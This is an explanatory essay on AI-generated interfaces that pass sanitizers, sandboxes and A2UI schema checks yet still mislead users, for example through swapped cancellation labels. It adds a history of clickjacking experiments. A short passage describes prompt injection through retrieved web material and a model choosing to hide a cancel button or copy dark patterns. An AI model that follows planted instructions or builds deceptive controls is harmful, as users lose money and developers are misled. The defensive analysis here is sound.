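# AI-generated interfaces that pass safety filters but mislead users

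## How models write interfaces, and what makes one misleading

A generated interface is screen content (buttons, forms, text, layout) that an AI model writes, either while a developer is building software or while somebody is using it. For example, a chatbot can answer a question with a calculator that it wrote a few seconds earlier and that no human has designed or reviewed.

Applications that show AI-generated interfaces usually check them first, mostly for code that could do harm when it runs. But an interface with no harmful code can still mislead users. A button can have the wrong label, or the option the user came for can be missing.

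An interface can mislead users when the visible text of a control does not describe what the control does, which designers and security researchers can call a label–action mismatch. For example, a dialog might ask "Do you want to end your membership?" and offer two buttons, "Cancel membership", which ends the membership, and "Keep membership", which closes the dialog. If the two labels are swapped and nothing else changes, a person who wants to leave presses "Cancel membership", the dialog closes, and the payments continue.

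### Displaying content and running code

A model produces a payload, the markup or structured data that describes an interface. Markup (on the web, usually HTML) is text with tags that mark one piece as a heading, another as a button and so on. A browser or app renders the payload by reading it, working out sizes and positions, and drawing the result. The user sees only the rendered page.

A payload contains content to display, such as the words "Keep membership", a colour or a picture. It may also contain code to run, which on the web is mostly JavaScript. Web security has long concentrated on this code because it can read other things on the page, send them elsewhere or change the page after it has appeared. A sanitizer is a program that strips markup of elements and attributes that could run code. A sandbox is an isolated area of a page where code can run but cannot reach the rest of the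 application, including the user's account details.

Neither a sanitizer nor a sandbox corrects the swapped labels. The sanitizer leaves them unchanged because they are content to display, and the sandbox doesn't change how they look.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each part of an interface as a finite state machine, M = (S, E, δ, s₀). S is the set of states the part can be in, E is the set of actions a user can take on it, δ is the rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and s₀ is the starting state. For the cancellation dialog, S is {asking, ended, kept} and E is {press left, press right}. The rule is δ(asking, press left) = ended and δ(asking, press right) = kept. M doesn't include the button labels, so swapping them leaves M unchanged, and both versions pass a test that checks only M. In the misleading version,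 δ doesn't match what the labels lead the user to expect.

### Routes from the model to the screen

The oldest method is to have a model write the interface's code during development. A developer asks for a page, may or may not review it, and publishes it, and every visitor then gets the same dialog. The person doing this no longer needs to be a professional. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a feature called Sites, which lets subscribers make a website in ChatGPT, review the changes and publish it. With this method, someone can at least test both buttons in a dialog before the public uses it.

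That chance disappears when the model writes the page at the moment of use, for one person. Google began offering this in its Gemini app and its search engine's AI Mode in November 2025 (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), and a later paper explains how it works (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026). The model receives the user's request with long instructions (about 3,000 words in an early prototype) and can use tools for web search and image generation. It then writes a complete HTML page. Small programs correct common faults in the output, and the user's browser displays the result as it stands. Chen and colleagues built a system with more steps. One model call writes a specification, another turns it into state machines, and another writes the HTML, styling and JavaScript. A language model then scores the candidates against a rubric made for that request, and the system rewrites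 the best one until it scores 90 out of 100 or has gone through five rounds.

Pages of this kind need JavaScript to work. A sanitizer that removed all scripts would break a calculator, for example, so an application has to rely on a sandbox for protection against such pages.

A more restrictive design gives the model a component catalogue, a fixed list of approved interface parts. The model writes structured data, such as a request for a confirmation box with a particular question and two button texts, and the application draws the box. The catalogue determines how the buttons look, but the model still chooses their text. A2UI, an open protocol from Google, works this way. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) lists Atlassian, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it. ChatGPT's newest answers seem to use a roughly similar design. The model composes their buttons, forms and charts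 from a library of components that it encountered in training, according to *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026).

Models have the least control over the interface in ordinary chat answers, which use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables, bold type and links. Even so, a link's visible text is separate from its address, so a chatbot could offer "Cancel membership" and "Keep membership" links with their addresses swapped.

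*Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from Runway, a video-generation company, that produces the screen as a stream of images, without any markup. The model generates each new frame from the user's clicks and drags and the frames before it. A separate language model keeps track of the session and writes prompts that specify what a click or drag should mean in the current scene. In one demonstration, the same drag on the same starting picture zooms in on a wrist in one run and measures the hand in another.

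Earlier systems of this type imitated existing software. NeuralOS, for example, draws an Ubuntu desktop frame by frame, so each button should do what it does in Ubuntu. Solaris has no original to compare against. If it drew the cancellation dialog, it would generate both the words on the buttons and the apparent result of pressing them, and a sanitizer would have no elements to inspect.

Solaris is not yet ready to handle a task like managing a membership. Alaluf and colleagues list stable, legible text among the unsolved problems, along with long sessions and support for screen readers, and they warn that in commercial uses "a convincing wrong answer is worse than no answer". In a study with 250 participants and nearly 7,500 judgments, participants judged that Solaris followed the requested interaction better in 62% of comparisons, against 25% for an interface that Claude Opus 5 had coded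 from the same starting image. But the requests included making an object float upward and panning a camera across a scene, which suit a video model, so the results are weak evidence of how well Solaris would handle forms and buttons.

### How far generated interfaces have spread

Two of the most widely used products on the internet now generate interfaces. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes Search designing layouts and assembling tables, graphs and simulations in real time. Verma's *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (2026) reports that by August the feature had launched worldwide in English in AI Mode and had started to reach AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. In Verma's example, a search for "ph scale" brings up an interactive visual, even though the user did not ask for an interface.

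OpenAI followed on 7 October 2026 with Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT place calculators, bill splitters, comparisons and games inside a conversation and choose the format automatically. Paying users got it first, and OpenAI scheduled the rollout to free accounts to start the next day. A week earlier, the company had begun letting plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services, show their own panels and forms next to the conversation. So a user may now see a button the model composed and a form an outside company supplied in the same window, and I doubt everyone can tell which is which.

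The companies have a good reason to do this, which is that people prefer it. Leviathan and colleagues took 100 prompts that users had submitted to LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, dropped eight of them, and showed raters pairs of answers in different formats. Raters preferred the generated page to the Markdown answer in 83% of cases and the Markdown answer in 14%. On a second set of prompts, all requests for information, the generated page won 90.5% of the time. Freelance web developers, whom the researchers paid $100 to $130 per page, still did better: raters chose the human's page in 50% of cases and the model's in 35%. (Some of the freelancers used AI tools themselves, which the instructions allowed.)

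The 83% should be discounted somewhat. Only two raters judged each result, giving fewer than 200 judgments for each pair of formats. They also saw finished pages, while a real user could wait a minute or two for the model to write one. Chen and colleagues also found a preference for generated interfaces, but it was less uniform. Their interfaces won 84% of comparisons with text answers from Claude 3.7 and 69% with GPT-4o. The Claude figure probably overstates the preference, because the researchers had removed the interactive pieces that Claude added to about a quarter of its answers.

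Neither study asked raters whether each control worked as labeled. Chen and colleagues asked about seven qualities, including usability, clarity, efficiency and looks. In the comparison with Claude, the widest margin was for looks, 89% to 3%. Leviathan and colleagues asked only which result the rater preferred. A good-looking cancellation dialog with its labels swapped could do well in either study unless a rater happened to press a button and check what it did. These results are strong evidence that generated interfaces will spread, but they don't show whether the interfaces mislead users.

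### What counts as misleading

An interface is misleading if it leads users to believe something false about what a control does or what options they have, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The exchanged labels pass that test easily. Other versions of the dialog are harder to judge. If the buttons are "Cancel" and "Continue", "Cancel" could mean ending the membership or calling off the request to end it. Neither word is false, but some people will guess wrong and be misled. Or suppose the buttons are "Pause for three months" and "Keep membership", and the way to leave is on a different page. Both labels accurately describe what the buttons do, but a reasonable person would wrongly conclude that pausing is the only alternative to keeping the membership.

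A dialog can also emphasize one choice over another, for example by making "Keep membership" large and bright and setting "Cancel membership" in small grey type. This is a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. It belongs to the class called interface interference, which works by visual emphasis, framing or hidden information. The dialog misleads users who mistake the grey text for a disabled button, but it is only pushy for users who read and understand both buttons, because they form no false belief. Dark patterns and misleading interfaces therefore only partly overlap, and the markup is not enough to determine whether a dialog is misleading.

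Some people will misread any interface, so I think this definition should compare rates of misunderstanding to avoid condemning everything. If 2 people in 100 misunderstand the plain dialog and 40 in 100 misunderstand the "Cancel"/"Continue" version, the wording accounts for most of the confusion. These numbers are invented, but experiments can supply real ones. A definition based on intent would also avoid the problem, and it suits questions of blame. But it would leave out every case in which a model got the buttons wrong by mistake, even though the user who is still paying for a membership has lost the same money.

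A drawback of defining the term by belief is that nobody can certify an interface from its payload alone. The payload may not even contain the action. A button labelled "Cancel membership" can send an ordinary request to the company's server, and only the server's response determines whether the membership ends.

### Where misleading interfaces come from

Outsiders can sometimes steer a model through the material it reads while writing an interface. Google's system looks things up on the web, and Chen and colleagues' pipeline fetches examples of other interfaces and gives them to the model along with the request. Anyone who can plant text in that material has some chance of influencing the page, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. A model writing the cancellation dialog might follow a planted instruction and word the buttons to suit the attacker, which would make both the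 developer and the user victims.

In other cases the developer asks for persuasion. A company that is losing subscribers may, without mentioning deceit, instruct the model to write a dialog that "reduces cancellations". A short instruction can affect a whole page. When Leviathan and colleagues tested colours and fonts by replacing the brief style section of their prompt with a more detailed one, the new style appeared throughout the generated pages, and the model adapted icons and generated images to match. It seems likely, though their experiment doesn't show it, that an instruction to keep customers would also affect a page's wording, button order and type size.

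A model can also produce a misleading interface when nobody intends it to, either by copying patterns from its training data or by mistake. Models learned what cancellation dialogs look like from existing websites, many of which are designed to discourage cancelling, so a model may make "Keep membership" the big, bright button just because such dialogs usually look that way.

The sample prompt that Leviathan and colleagues published forbids placeholder controls and mock functionality, and tells the model to remove any element with no working system behind it. These rules suggest that models sometimes produce such elements by mistake. A "Cancel membership" button connected to nothing misleads users even if no one intended it to, because a person who presses it can reasonably believe they have cancelled. Newer models make fewer errors of some kinds. On the LMArena prompts, the share of outputs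 with errors fell from 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to zero for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. But the errors the paper discusses are faults in the JavaScript, styling or HTML, and a button can do nothing, or do the wrong thing, on a page with no such faults.

These origins can combine, as when a developer asks for fewer cancellations and the model decides to hide the cancel button. Distinguishing them still matters because a remedy for one may not work for another. Screening web material for planted instructions will not stop a company that wants to confuse its customers, and a developer can follow a rule against confusing customers yet still release a page with a dead button that nobody noticed. An investigator usually cannot identify the origin from the finished dialog, since planted text, a sales target and a simple mistake can all produce the same two swapped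 labels. The investigator would also need the developer's instructions and whatever the model had read before it wrote the page.

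## What sanitizers, sandboxes and component catalogues check

An application can rarely trace the origin of a misleading interface, so developers check what each interface contains. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends such checks in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Under "improper output handling", OWASP advises developers to treat a model like any other user, validate its output before passing it on, and encode text so that a browser displays it instead of running it. That entry mostly covers technical harms, such as a script running in the user's browser or a command running on the company's server. OWASP treats people's over-reliance on wrong output as a separate problem.

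Developers follow this advice in different ways, depending on how much freedom they give the model. Some clean the model's HTML, some run it in an isolated frame, and some accept only structured data that refers to approved components. Most of what follows comes from specifications and published threat models, which list the attacks that designers want to stop. These documents are reliable sources on what a filter should catch, but they contain little about how carefully developers use filters in their applications.

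### How an HTML sanitizer works

Sanitizers exist to stop cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker runs their own script inside someone else's web page. According to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, the attacker can then watch and alter what the user does there, and can keep stealing data until somebody fixes the vulnerability.

The best-known sanitizer is DOMPurify, a JavaScript library downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month. It parses the HTML into a tree of elements, checks each element and attribute against an allowlist of permitted ones, and removes any that aren't on it. It then returns the cleaned HTML, usually as a string, for the application to insert into the page.

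The last step has a weakness because the browser has to parse the string again, and the second parse doesn't always produce the same tree as the first. In an attack called mutation XSS, markup that was harmless in the first tree turns into a script in the second. Browser makers have therefore started to build a sanitizer into the browser itself, the HTML Sanitizer API. Frederik Braun, who is helping to write the specification, explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that the API's core is a single method, setHTML(). It cleans the HTML and puts the result straight into the page, so the browser has no intermediate string to parse again.

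MDN's *Element* page on setHTML(), part of Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describes how the method sanitizes a string of HTML. The browser first parses the string and drops any element that can't occur at that place in the page, such as a table column outside a table. It then removes whatever the developer's configuration doesn't allow. Finally, it removes anything that could run a script, even if the developer explicitly allowed it, and inserts what is left.

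WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, a chapter of the HTML Standard, describes three possible outcomes for each element: the browser keeps it, removes it with everything inside it, or removes the tags and keeps the contents. The browser also removes link addresses that begin with "javascript:", because they run code when somebody clicks the link, and leaves ordinary addresses alone. It never compares a link's address with the link's visible text.

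In February 2026, Firefox 148 became the first browser to ship the standardized Sanitizer API. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced it for Chrome 146 two weeks later. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* also lists Edge 146 as supporting it, but still listed Safari as unsupported as of August 2026. A site with visitors on iPhones therefore still needs a library such as DOMPurify.

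### What sanitizers promise

WHATWG guarantees that the HTML Sanitizer API's "safe" methods, including setHTML(), never produce markup that executes a script. If any configuration let a script through, WHATWG would consider that a bug.

WHATWG also lists security problems that the API can't prevent or prevents only under some conditions. A server may have put a script into the page before the browser's sanitizer runs. Malicious markup may use names that collide with names in the application's code and confuse it, and the API's default configuration doesn't specifically guard against this. Innocent-looking markup may cause a JavaScript library already on the page to run an attacker's code. Mutation XSS comes back if a developer converts the cleaned tree into a string and parses it again. All of these attacks target software, and the list doesn't include the case of a person who reads a false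 label and believes it.

DOMPurify sanitizes HTML and prevents XSS attacks, according to its own description, and its developers keep a public catalogue of the parsing and naming tricks it defends against. If an application configures DOMPurify to allow an attribute that can run code, and an attacker then exploits that attribute, the developers consider the application responsible.

MDN goes further than either, stating that the default configuration of setHTML() prevents XSS "as well as other attacks like clickjacking or spoofing". Clickjacking means tricking a user into acting on a control other than the one they think they are using, and spoofing means imitating something the user trusts. If MDN were right, a sanitizer would already stop some misleading interfaces.

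MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration* explains that the default settings remove some markup that can't run scripts, because attackers might still use it to deceive people. WICG's *HTML Sanitizer API*, a draft from January 2026, gives the full allowlist. It keeps headings, paragraphs, lists, tables and links but removes buttons, forms, input fields, images, frames and inline styles, which makes it much harder to imitate a bank's login page.

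These settings also break the cancellation dialog from the previous section. The browser removes both buttons and their labels, leaving the user with the question "Do you want to end your membership?" and no way to answer it. But if the model writes the two choices as links, the browser keeps their text and addresses, even if somebody has swapped the addresses. The allowlist also keeps many elements of SVG, the web's format for drawings, and attributes for colour, size and opacity, so the model retains some control over appearance. These settings are more fairly described as making misleading interfaces harder to produce than as preventing them.

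A developer who wants to allow generated buttons has to replace the default settings, which removes more protection than they might expect. According to MDN, once a developer supplies a custom configuration, the browser automatically removes only items that can run scripts and stops applying the extra precautions against spoofing. Braun points out in *Composing Sanitizer configurations* that an empty configuration removes only scripts and their equivalents. DOMPurify has long allowed buttons and forms by default, so developers who use that library may never have had the extra precautions.

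A sanitizer can even make an accurate interface misleading. The safe methods always strip event handlers, the attributes that hold code to run when somebody clicks. Suppose the developer allows buttons and the model writes a "Cancel membership" button that relies on an event handler. The sanitizer, working as specified, keeps the button and its label but removes the handler. Unless the application attaches its own action, the user can press the button, see no error and continue to pay.

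### Sandboxed frames and MCP Apps

Browsers can display a page that needs its scripts in a sandboxed frame, which embeds it in another page with restricted permissions. At the strictest setting, the framed page can't run scripts, submit forms, open windows or replace the page around it, and the browser treats it as if it came from an unrelated site. The application then restores the permissions the framed page needs, typically permission to run scripts, but keeps the separation. A script in the frame can change anything the frame displays, but it can't read the application's cookies, its stored data or the rest of the page.

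The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to give language models access to outside tools and data. MCP Apps extends it so that a tool can supply an interface as well as an answer. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tool returns the address of an interface and the application loads prewritten HTML and displays it in a sandboxed frame. The application's owner can review this HTML in advance, which is an advantage over a page that a model writes on the spot, but scripts in the frame can still change the text later.

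The frame's contents can't extend beyond its rectangle, so they can't cover the application's own buttons. The sandbox also stops a script in the frame from reading a password stored in the application. But it doesn't protect information that users hand over voluntarily, and a user may type the same password into a form in the frame because the form looks like the application's own.

To affect anything outside, the frame has to send the application a message, for example a request to run the tool that ends a membership. The application can refuse the request or ask the user to confirm it first. But the isolation also prevents the surrounding page from reading what the frame currently displays, so the application can't check which words were on the button that the user pressed. It may still have the original HTML, but that shows the button's wording only if no script has changed it since.

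### What A2UI checks

A2UI, an open protocol started by Google, avoids the problem of untrusted code by not accepting any code. Its designers wanted a format that would be "safe like data, but expressive like code", a phrase still used to introduce A2UI. In A2UI's documents, "agent" means the model-based program that describes the interface.

A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) recommends a three-step loop. The developer prompts the model with the desired interface, the catalogue of permitted components and some valid examples. The model writes the interface description as JSON, a common notation for structured data. A validator then checks the JSON against a schema, which defines the required fields and the type of value each one takes. If the JSON fails, the validator's error message can go back to the model, which tries again. If it passes, a renderer assembles the components and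 draws them in the application's own style.

The protocol's Basic catalogue has 18 components, including Text, Image, Button, Slider and Modal (a dialog that appears over the main content). A2UI's developers expect most finished applications to define their own catalogue. A validator can check that a field contains text where the schema requires it, that there are no unknown fields, and that any component referred to by another exists. A catalogue can also restrict nesting, for example by allowing menu items only inside menus.

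Some checks happen while the interface is running. The function that opens a web address works only when the user acts, so an agent can't send them to another site unprompted. This rule confirms that the user clicked, but they may have expected the click to do something else.

There are good reasons to restrict form like this. Running code that a language model has just written is risky, and Google argues that a format without code, limited to components the application's owner has approved, reduces the risk of injected interfaces and other vulnerabilities. The application also controls how everything looks. Version 1.0 removed the settings that let an agent choose brand colours, and a payload that contains them is invalid. Generated panels inherit the application's accessibility features, which a page in a frame may not. Other software can read a short list of components far more easily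 than a page of HTML and JavaScript, so an agent that supervises others can inspect what they are about to show. The validation loop also catches accidental errors, such as a button that points to a label the model left out.

But when an outside agent's form looks exactly like the application's own, users lose a visual mismatch that may have helped them recognize that the form came from another company. Google describes frames as visually disjointed because they rarely match the surrounding application, and presents A2UI's native appearance as an improvement.

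The README for A2UI's Lit renderer (Lit is a tool for building web interfaces) tells developers to treat every interface description as untrusted, and warns that a malicious agent could spoof a legitimate interface for phishing. It makes the developer responsible for protection and suggests sanitizing input, restricting which scripts a page may load, isolating embedded content and handling credentials securely. These measures are useful against malicious scripts and stolen data, but none of them addresses spoofing, because none involves comparing a button's label with what the button does.

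How strict A2UI is in practice also depends on the catalogue. Developers can connect any existing component to the protocol, including a frame that holds ordinary web content, and are responsible for the security policy of such components. An application with 18 plain components in its catalogue and one with a general-purpose frame can both use A2UI correctly, but the second lets an agent show users a much wider range of content.

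### Why a valid payload can still mislead

In an A2UI payload, a button's label and its action are in different places. The Button component has one field that points to its label, which is a separate Text component, and another that describes an event to send when somebody presses the button. The cancellation dialog needs two of each:

| Field | Plain dialog | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the left button | Cancel membership | Keep membership |
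| Event from the left button | End the membership | End the membership |
| Text on the right button | Keep membership | Cancel membership |
| Event from the right button | Close the dialog | Close the dialog |

A validator accepts both versions because each label is text, each event has a name, and each button points to a label that exists. The schema has no rule connecting the words in the first row with the event in the second. A2UI's accessibility rules describe a related limit: "JSON Schema cannot tell which component properties hold visible text labels". A schema check therefore can't compare those labels with anything.

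Two optional fields add more descriptions of the same button, and the schema doesn't compare these with the action either. One is a label for screen readers, the programs that read interfaces aloud, and is useful when a terse button needs a fuller spoken name. If the agent supplies this label, it overrides the visible text, so a blind user could hear "Cancel membership" for a button that shows "Keep membership" on the screen. The other field is a sentence that describes what the user did and is sent back to the agent with the event. If the model writes "Customer asked to leave" there, that sentence may end up in a record of the conversation, whatever the customer read on the button.

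Reversing the order of the buttons is also valid, but it is less misleading than swapping their labels. If each button keeps its own label and event, both labels remain true, and a careful reader will choose correctly. Reordering misleads people who act from habit, such as a customer who has learned that the right-hand button in this application always means "no". Leaving out the "Cancel membership" button is also valid, because the schema doesn't require a dialog to offer every option the user might want.

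The general argument is easier to see in symbols. Let p be the payload and V(p) the validator's verdict, valid or invalid. Let r be the result on the screen, a(c) what control c does, and e(c, r) what a person looking at r expects c to do. The interface misleads that person about c when

e(c, r) ≠ a(c).

Validity V depends only on the payload p. The drawn result r also depends on the application's styles and the screen size, the action a(c) also depends on what a server does when it receives the event, and the user's expectation e(c, r) also depends on their language and habits. Deception is a relation between the payload, the result, the action and the expectation.

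The swapped labels show only that this validator misses the problem. A better one could check which labels go with which events. A stronger example involves two companies that send the same payload, a plain dialog whose "Cancel membership" button sends the event for ending the membership. The first company's server ends the membership when the event arrives. The second company's server records an "interest in leaving" and keeps charging. Only the second company's dialog misleads, but any V must give the same verdict on both because the payloads are identical.

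The specification includes a similar case, an example contact form whose accompanying data ticks a box labelled "Subscribe to our newsletter". The tick is accurate and convenient if the user has already subscribed, but on a new user's form it is a choice the company has made for them and that they may not notice, which is a familiar dark pattern. The example also fills in a name, an email address and a phone number, so it probably depicts a returning user, but the payload would look the same for a new one.

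In A2UI, a button's label can take its text from the application's data, and the agent can update that data after the interface has appeared without resending the button. The label may therefore differ from the one somebody reviewed, even if each message was valid when it arrived. An action can also fail after the click. The renderer then reports an error to the agent, but A2UI lets the renderer's developer decide whether to tell the user. A customer whose cancellation failed might therefore see the same screen as before and assume that it worked.

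The filters in this section were built for a different purpose, but security specialists do recognize this general kind of fault. The industry's shared list of software weaknesses has an entry, CWE-451, for interfaces that misrepresent critical information, and AegisUI tests whether software can detect payloads that pass validation and still mislead.

### Deception with formal signs

No check of the payload alone can catch every misleading interface, but many deceptive designs depend on visual tricks that a program can measure. For example, a program can compare coordinates to detect that another element covers the "Cancel membership" label, or read the label's size to detect that it is only six pixels high.

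Faint text has a standard measure as well. The accessibility guidelines of the World Wide Web Consortium define the contrast between two colours as

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white scores 21. Pale grey text with a luminance of 0.6 on a white background scores 1.05 / 0.65, or about 1.6, while the guidelines ask for at least 4.5 for text of ordinary size. A program could therefore flag a pale grey "Cancel membership" without understanding either word.

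Checks like these need the rendered page, because a payload may not specify the background colour or the final size of the text. They also produce false alarms, since a dialog is supposed to cover the page beneath it and designers often make disabled buttons pale on purpose. The guidelines exempt disabled controls from the contrast rule, so a program would have to check whether a pale button is disabled before flagging its colour. Still, browsers already enforce limits of this type on a few of their own controls, which web pages can restyle only within a fixed range.

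A small catalogue can make such checks largely unnecessary, because an agent that can only arrange 18 components in rows, columns and cards, in the application's colours, has few ways to hide one button behind another or shrink a label until nobody can read it. An agent that can write any HTML has far more ways to do so. This is the best argument for A2UI as a protection against deception, and it goes beyond the usual argument about scripts.

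An agent can still mislead users even with the Basic catalogue. Buttons come in a "primary" and a "borderless" variant, so an agent can make "Keep membership" prominent and leave "Cancel membership" looking like ordinary text. The Image component displays whatever picture is at a given address, and a picture can contain words that a check of the text fields won't detect. The agent also still writes the labels, so a catalogue reduces visual tricks much more than verbal ones.

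A developer can restrict the words too. An application's own catalogue could include a finished cancellation dialog with both labels and both actions fixed, so that the agent decides only when to show it. Or the application could keep a list of approved labels for each sensitive event and reject a payload that puts "Keep membership" on a button that ends the membership. A2UI's format makes such a rule fairly easy to write, because the label and the event are separate fields that a program can look up. With HTML and JavaScript, the program would first have to work out what the button does.

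Under a rule like that, the swapped labels would fail validation, so the validator would be checking part of their meaning as well as their format. However, the developer would first have to decide which words honestly describe ending a membership. The list would need translations and enough variety for the agent to phrase things naturally, and it would work only if the server did what the event's name suggests. The effort is probably worth it for cancelling, paying and deleting, since an application has a limited number of such actions and its owner knows them all. A developer cannot write the list in advance for a button that a model invents in response to an unexpected request.

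## Experiments on clickjacking and disguised controls

When a misleading control gets past a filter, only the user is left to notice it. Security researchers have measured how often users do notice, mostly in experiments on clickjacking. In classic clickjacking, a malicious page loads a real page from another site in an invisible frame and lines up one of its buttons with something the user wants to press. If the user is logged in to the other site, the click works there like any other and can post a link, place an order or turn on a webcam.

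### From a rejected bug report to a named attack

In 2002 Jesse Ruderman told the developers of the Mozilla browser, the forerunner of Firefox, that framed pages were transparent by default, so a site could frame a page from Amazon and mix its own content with it (*iframe content background defaults to transparent*). One developer answered that transparency added no risk because an attacker could already put things on top of a frame or copy Amazon's page, and that "users must not trust IFRAMEd content in untrusted sites". Ruderman replied that a click in the real Amazon frame used his Amazon login and could cost him money.

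The developer also argued that content underneath a frame was less dangerous than content on top because it never receives clicks. Clickjacking depends on that property. The user sees a harmless button underneath, but the click goes to the invisible page above it.

Ruderman suggested that the browser could grey out a partly covered frame and ignore clicks on it, which is close to what researchers proposed ten years later. The developers worried about the effect on ordinary sites, whose menus often open over framed advertisements. One of them asked for an example of an attack, and they closed the report without making the change.

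Two security researchers, Jeremiah Grossman and Robert Hansen, named the attack in 2008. *Six-day antedating of "clickjacking"* (Hugo, 2016) traces the word to the title of their planned conference talk, listed on 12 September 2008. Grossman told CGISecurity (2008) that they had found the technique about 18 months earlier and had later heard that browser makers had known of it since 2002. They withheld the details because Adobe wanted time to fix its Flash Player. On 7 October, another researcher published a demonstration that took over a visitor's webcam, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe releases Flash Player workaround to defend against clickjacking attack* (2008).

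### Forbidding a page to appear in a frame

The standard defence lets a site's owner forbid other sites from framing its pages. The server sends each page with either the X-Frame-Options header, which Internet Explorer introduced in 2009, or the newer frame-ancestors directive. The browser then does not display the page inside another site's frame, so the attacker has no real button to hide.

*How has use of framing protection security headers changed* (Kopriva, 2026) reports that 29.7% of the million most popular domains use one of these headers, up from 14.4% in 2023. Among the top thousand, the share fell from 27.1% to 23.1%. Kopriva thinks this drop is probably because the list now includes more domains that don't serve ordinary web pages. Sites without a header are also safer than they used to be. According to the security researcher Yibelo (2024), modern browsers by default don't send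 a site's login cookies when another site frames it, so the framed page treats the user as logged out and a stolen click achieves little.

Frame restrictions don't suit every button, though. A Facebook Like button or a PayPal payment button is useful because it works on other companies' sites, so its owner can't forbid framing altogether.

The restrictions also don't stop attacks that use separate browser windows. Yibelo described one, DoubleClickjacking, in which the screen changes after the first click of a double-click, too late for people to hold back the second. Most of the sites he contacted chose to fix the problem. One remedy disables important buttons until the visitor moves the mouse or presses a key, and Yibelo lists Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub among the sites with a similar protection. Researchers had already tested people on the same weakness in 2012, although Yibelo presented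 the attack as a new variation.

### When a click counts as consent

That earlier test was part of the first user study of clickjacking. In *Clickjacking* (2012), Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues argued that a click expresses a decision only if the user can see the whole control, the pointer on the screen is the real one, and the user has had time to take in what they are about to press. They called this context integrity and designed a browser defence, InContext, based on it.

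With InContext, a site marks a control as sensitive. When somebody clicks it, the browser takes a screenshot of that part of the screen, draws the control by itself on a blank surface, and compares the two pictures. Let s(u) be the picture on the screen at moment u, d(u) the picture of the control drawn alone, and T a minimum time. In simplified form, the browser delivers a click at time t only if

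s(u) = d(u) for every moment u from t − T to t.

Otherwise it cancels the click and notifies the site. Further rules protect the pointer, for example by freezing the rest of the screen as the pointer approaches the control. A prototype for Internet Explorer 9 added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click. The prototype didn't include the pointer rules, which the researchers simulated on their test pages.

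In February 2012, researchers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and offered each 25 cents for about a minute's work. They randomly assigned participants to 27 groups and used harmless copies of the sensitive buttons. They then excluded 370 people who had taken part before and 1,087 whom they couldn't confirm were logged in to Facebook, as some tests required, leaving 2,064 participants.

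One experiment tested whether people can lose track of the real pointer. Participants watched a loud video advertisement with a "skip" link on a page that also showed a webcam permission box. Without any trick, 4 of 68 people pressed "Allow". When the page openly told people to press "Allow" to skip the video, 6 of 73 did. With the pointer trick, 31 of 72 did, or 43%. The trick is probably more effective than that, because only about half of the first group tried to skip the video. If the same was true of the tricked group, the trick worked on roughly 84% of those who tried. Freezing the screen around the permission box reduced the number who pressed "Allow" to 3 of 72.

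The double-click attack tricked 43 of 90 people into granting access to a simulated Google account. It failed on many of the others because their computers were slow to show the new window. When the page ignored clicks for the first quarter of a second after the window appeared, the attack tricked only 2 of 91 people. Requiring people to move the pointer into the window from outside stopped the attack for all 88 people in that group.

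The highest figure, 98%, comes from a game that rewarded fast clicking and offered a $100 prize to keep players engaged. A Facebook Like button appeared during the game, and 83 of 84 people pressed it. But in a comparison group, where the button appeared in plain view as the next thing to press, with no tampering, 83 of 84 people also pressed it. Similarly, 69 of 71 people pressed a webcam permission button. The 98% is therefore weak evidence about clickjacking and much better evidence that a game can make people ignore what a button means.

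To isolate the effect of their defence, Huang and colleagues counted people as tricked only if they clicked the first time their pointer entered the button. By that count, the strongest defence cut the number tricked from 78 of 84 to 1 of 71, although 45 of those 71 people eventually pressed the button.

Some participants may have understood the button and not minded pressing it. The follow-up survey can't settle this, because some people denied clicking even though the logs showed them moving the pointer around the button for several seconds before they pressed it. Huang and colleagues did not try to protect people from what they call social engineering, such as surrounding a genuine Like button with pictures from a charity. That is reasonable for a defence against clickjacking, but it excludes many of the ways an interface can mislead.

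### Visible buttons that people don't notice

In 2012, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) drafted a standard that would have let sites ask browsers for protection similar to InContext. Huang was one of the editors of the draft, *User Interface Safety Directives for Content Security Policy*.

In *Clickjacking Revisited* (2014), Akhawe, He and colleagues objected that the draft treated a visible control as one the user had noticed. A user has to pay attention to a control, recognize it, and then decide to act, and any of these steps can fail while the control is in full view. The researchers tested this with five games. In each one, a copy of a Like button stayed uncovered for at least a second before the click, longer than the draft's default minimum of 800 milliseconds, and the real pointer was visible when the user clicked. A browser that followed the draft would have accepted all of these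 clicks.

| Human limit | People counted | Tricked |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrecting when the pointer seems to drift | 71 | 99% |
| Seeing little detail at the edge of vision | 86 | 55% |
| Reacting to a cue before noticing a reason to stop | 62 | 53% |
| Misjudging the position of a fast-moving object | 79 | 29% |
| Being unable to interrupt a practised movement | 90 | 20% |

The study had 568 participants, but the table leaves out those who said they had pressed the button on purpose or wouldn't mind having "liked" the game. If everyone who played is counted, the top figure falls from 99% to about 57%. Akhawe and colleagues also used the same survey questions that had produced unreliable answers in 2012. They report no comparison group that saw the button without a trick, and in the earlier study such a group had changed how the 98% could be interpreted. Even the lower figures are evidence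 against a rule that relies on a second of visibility.

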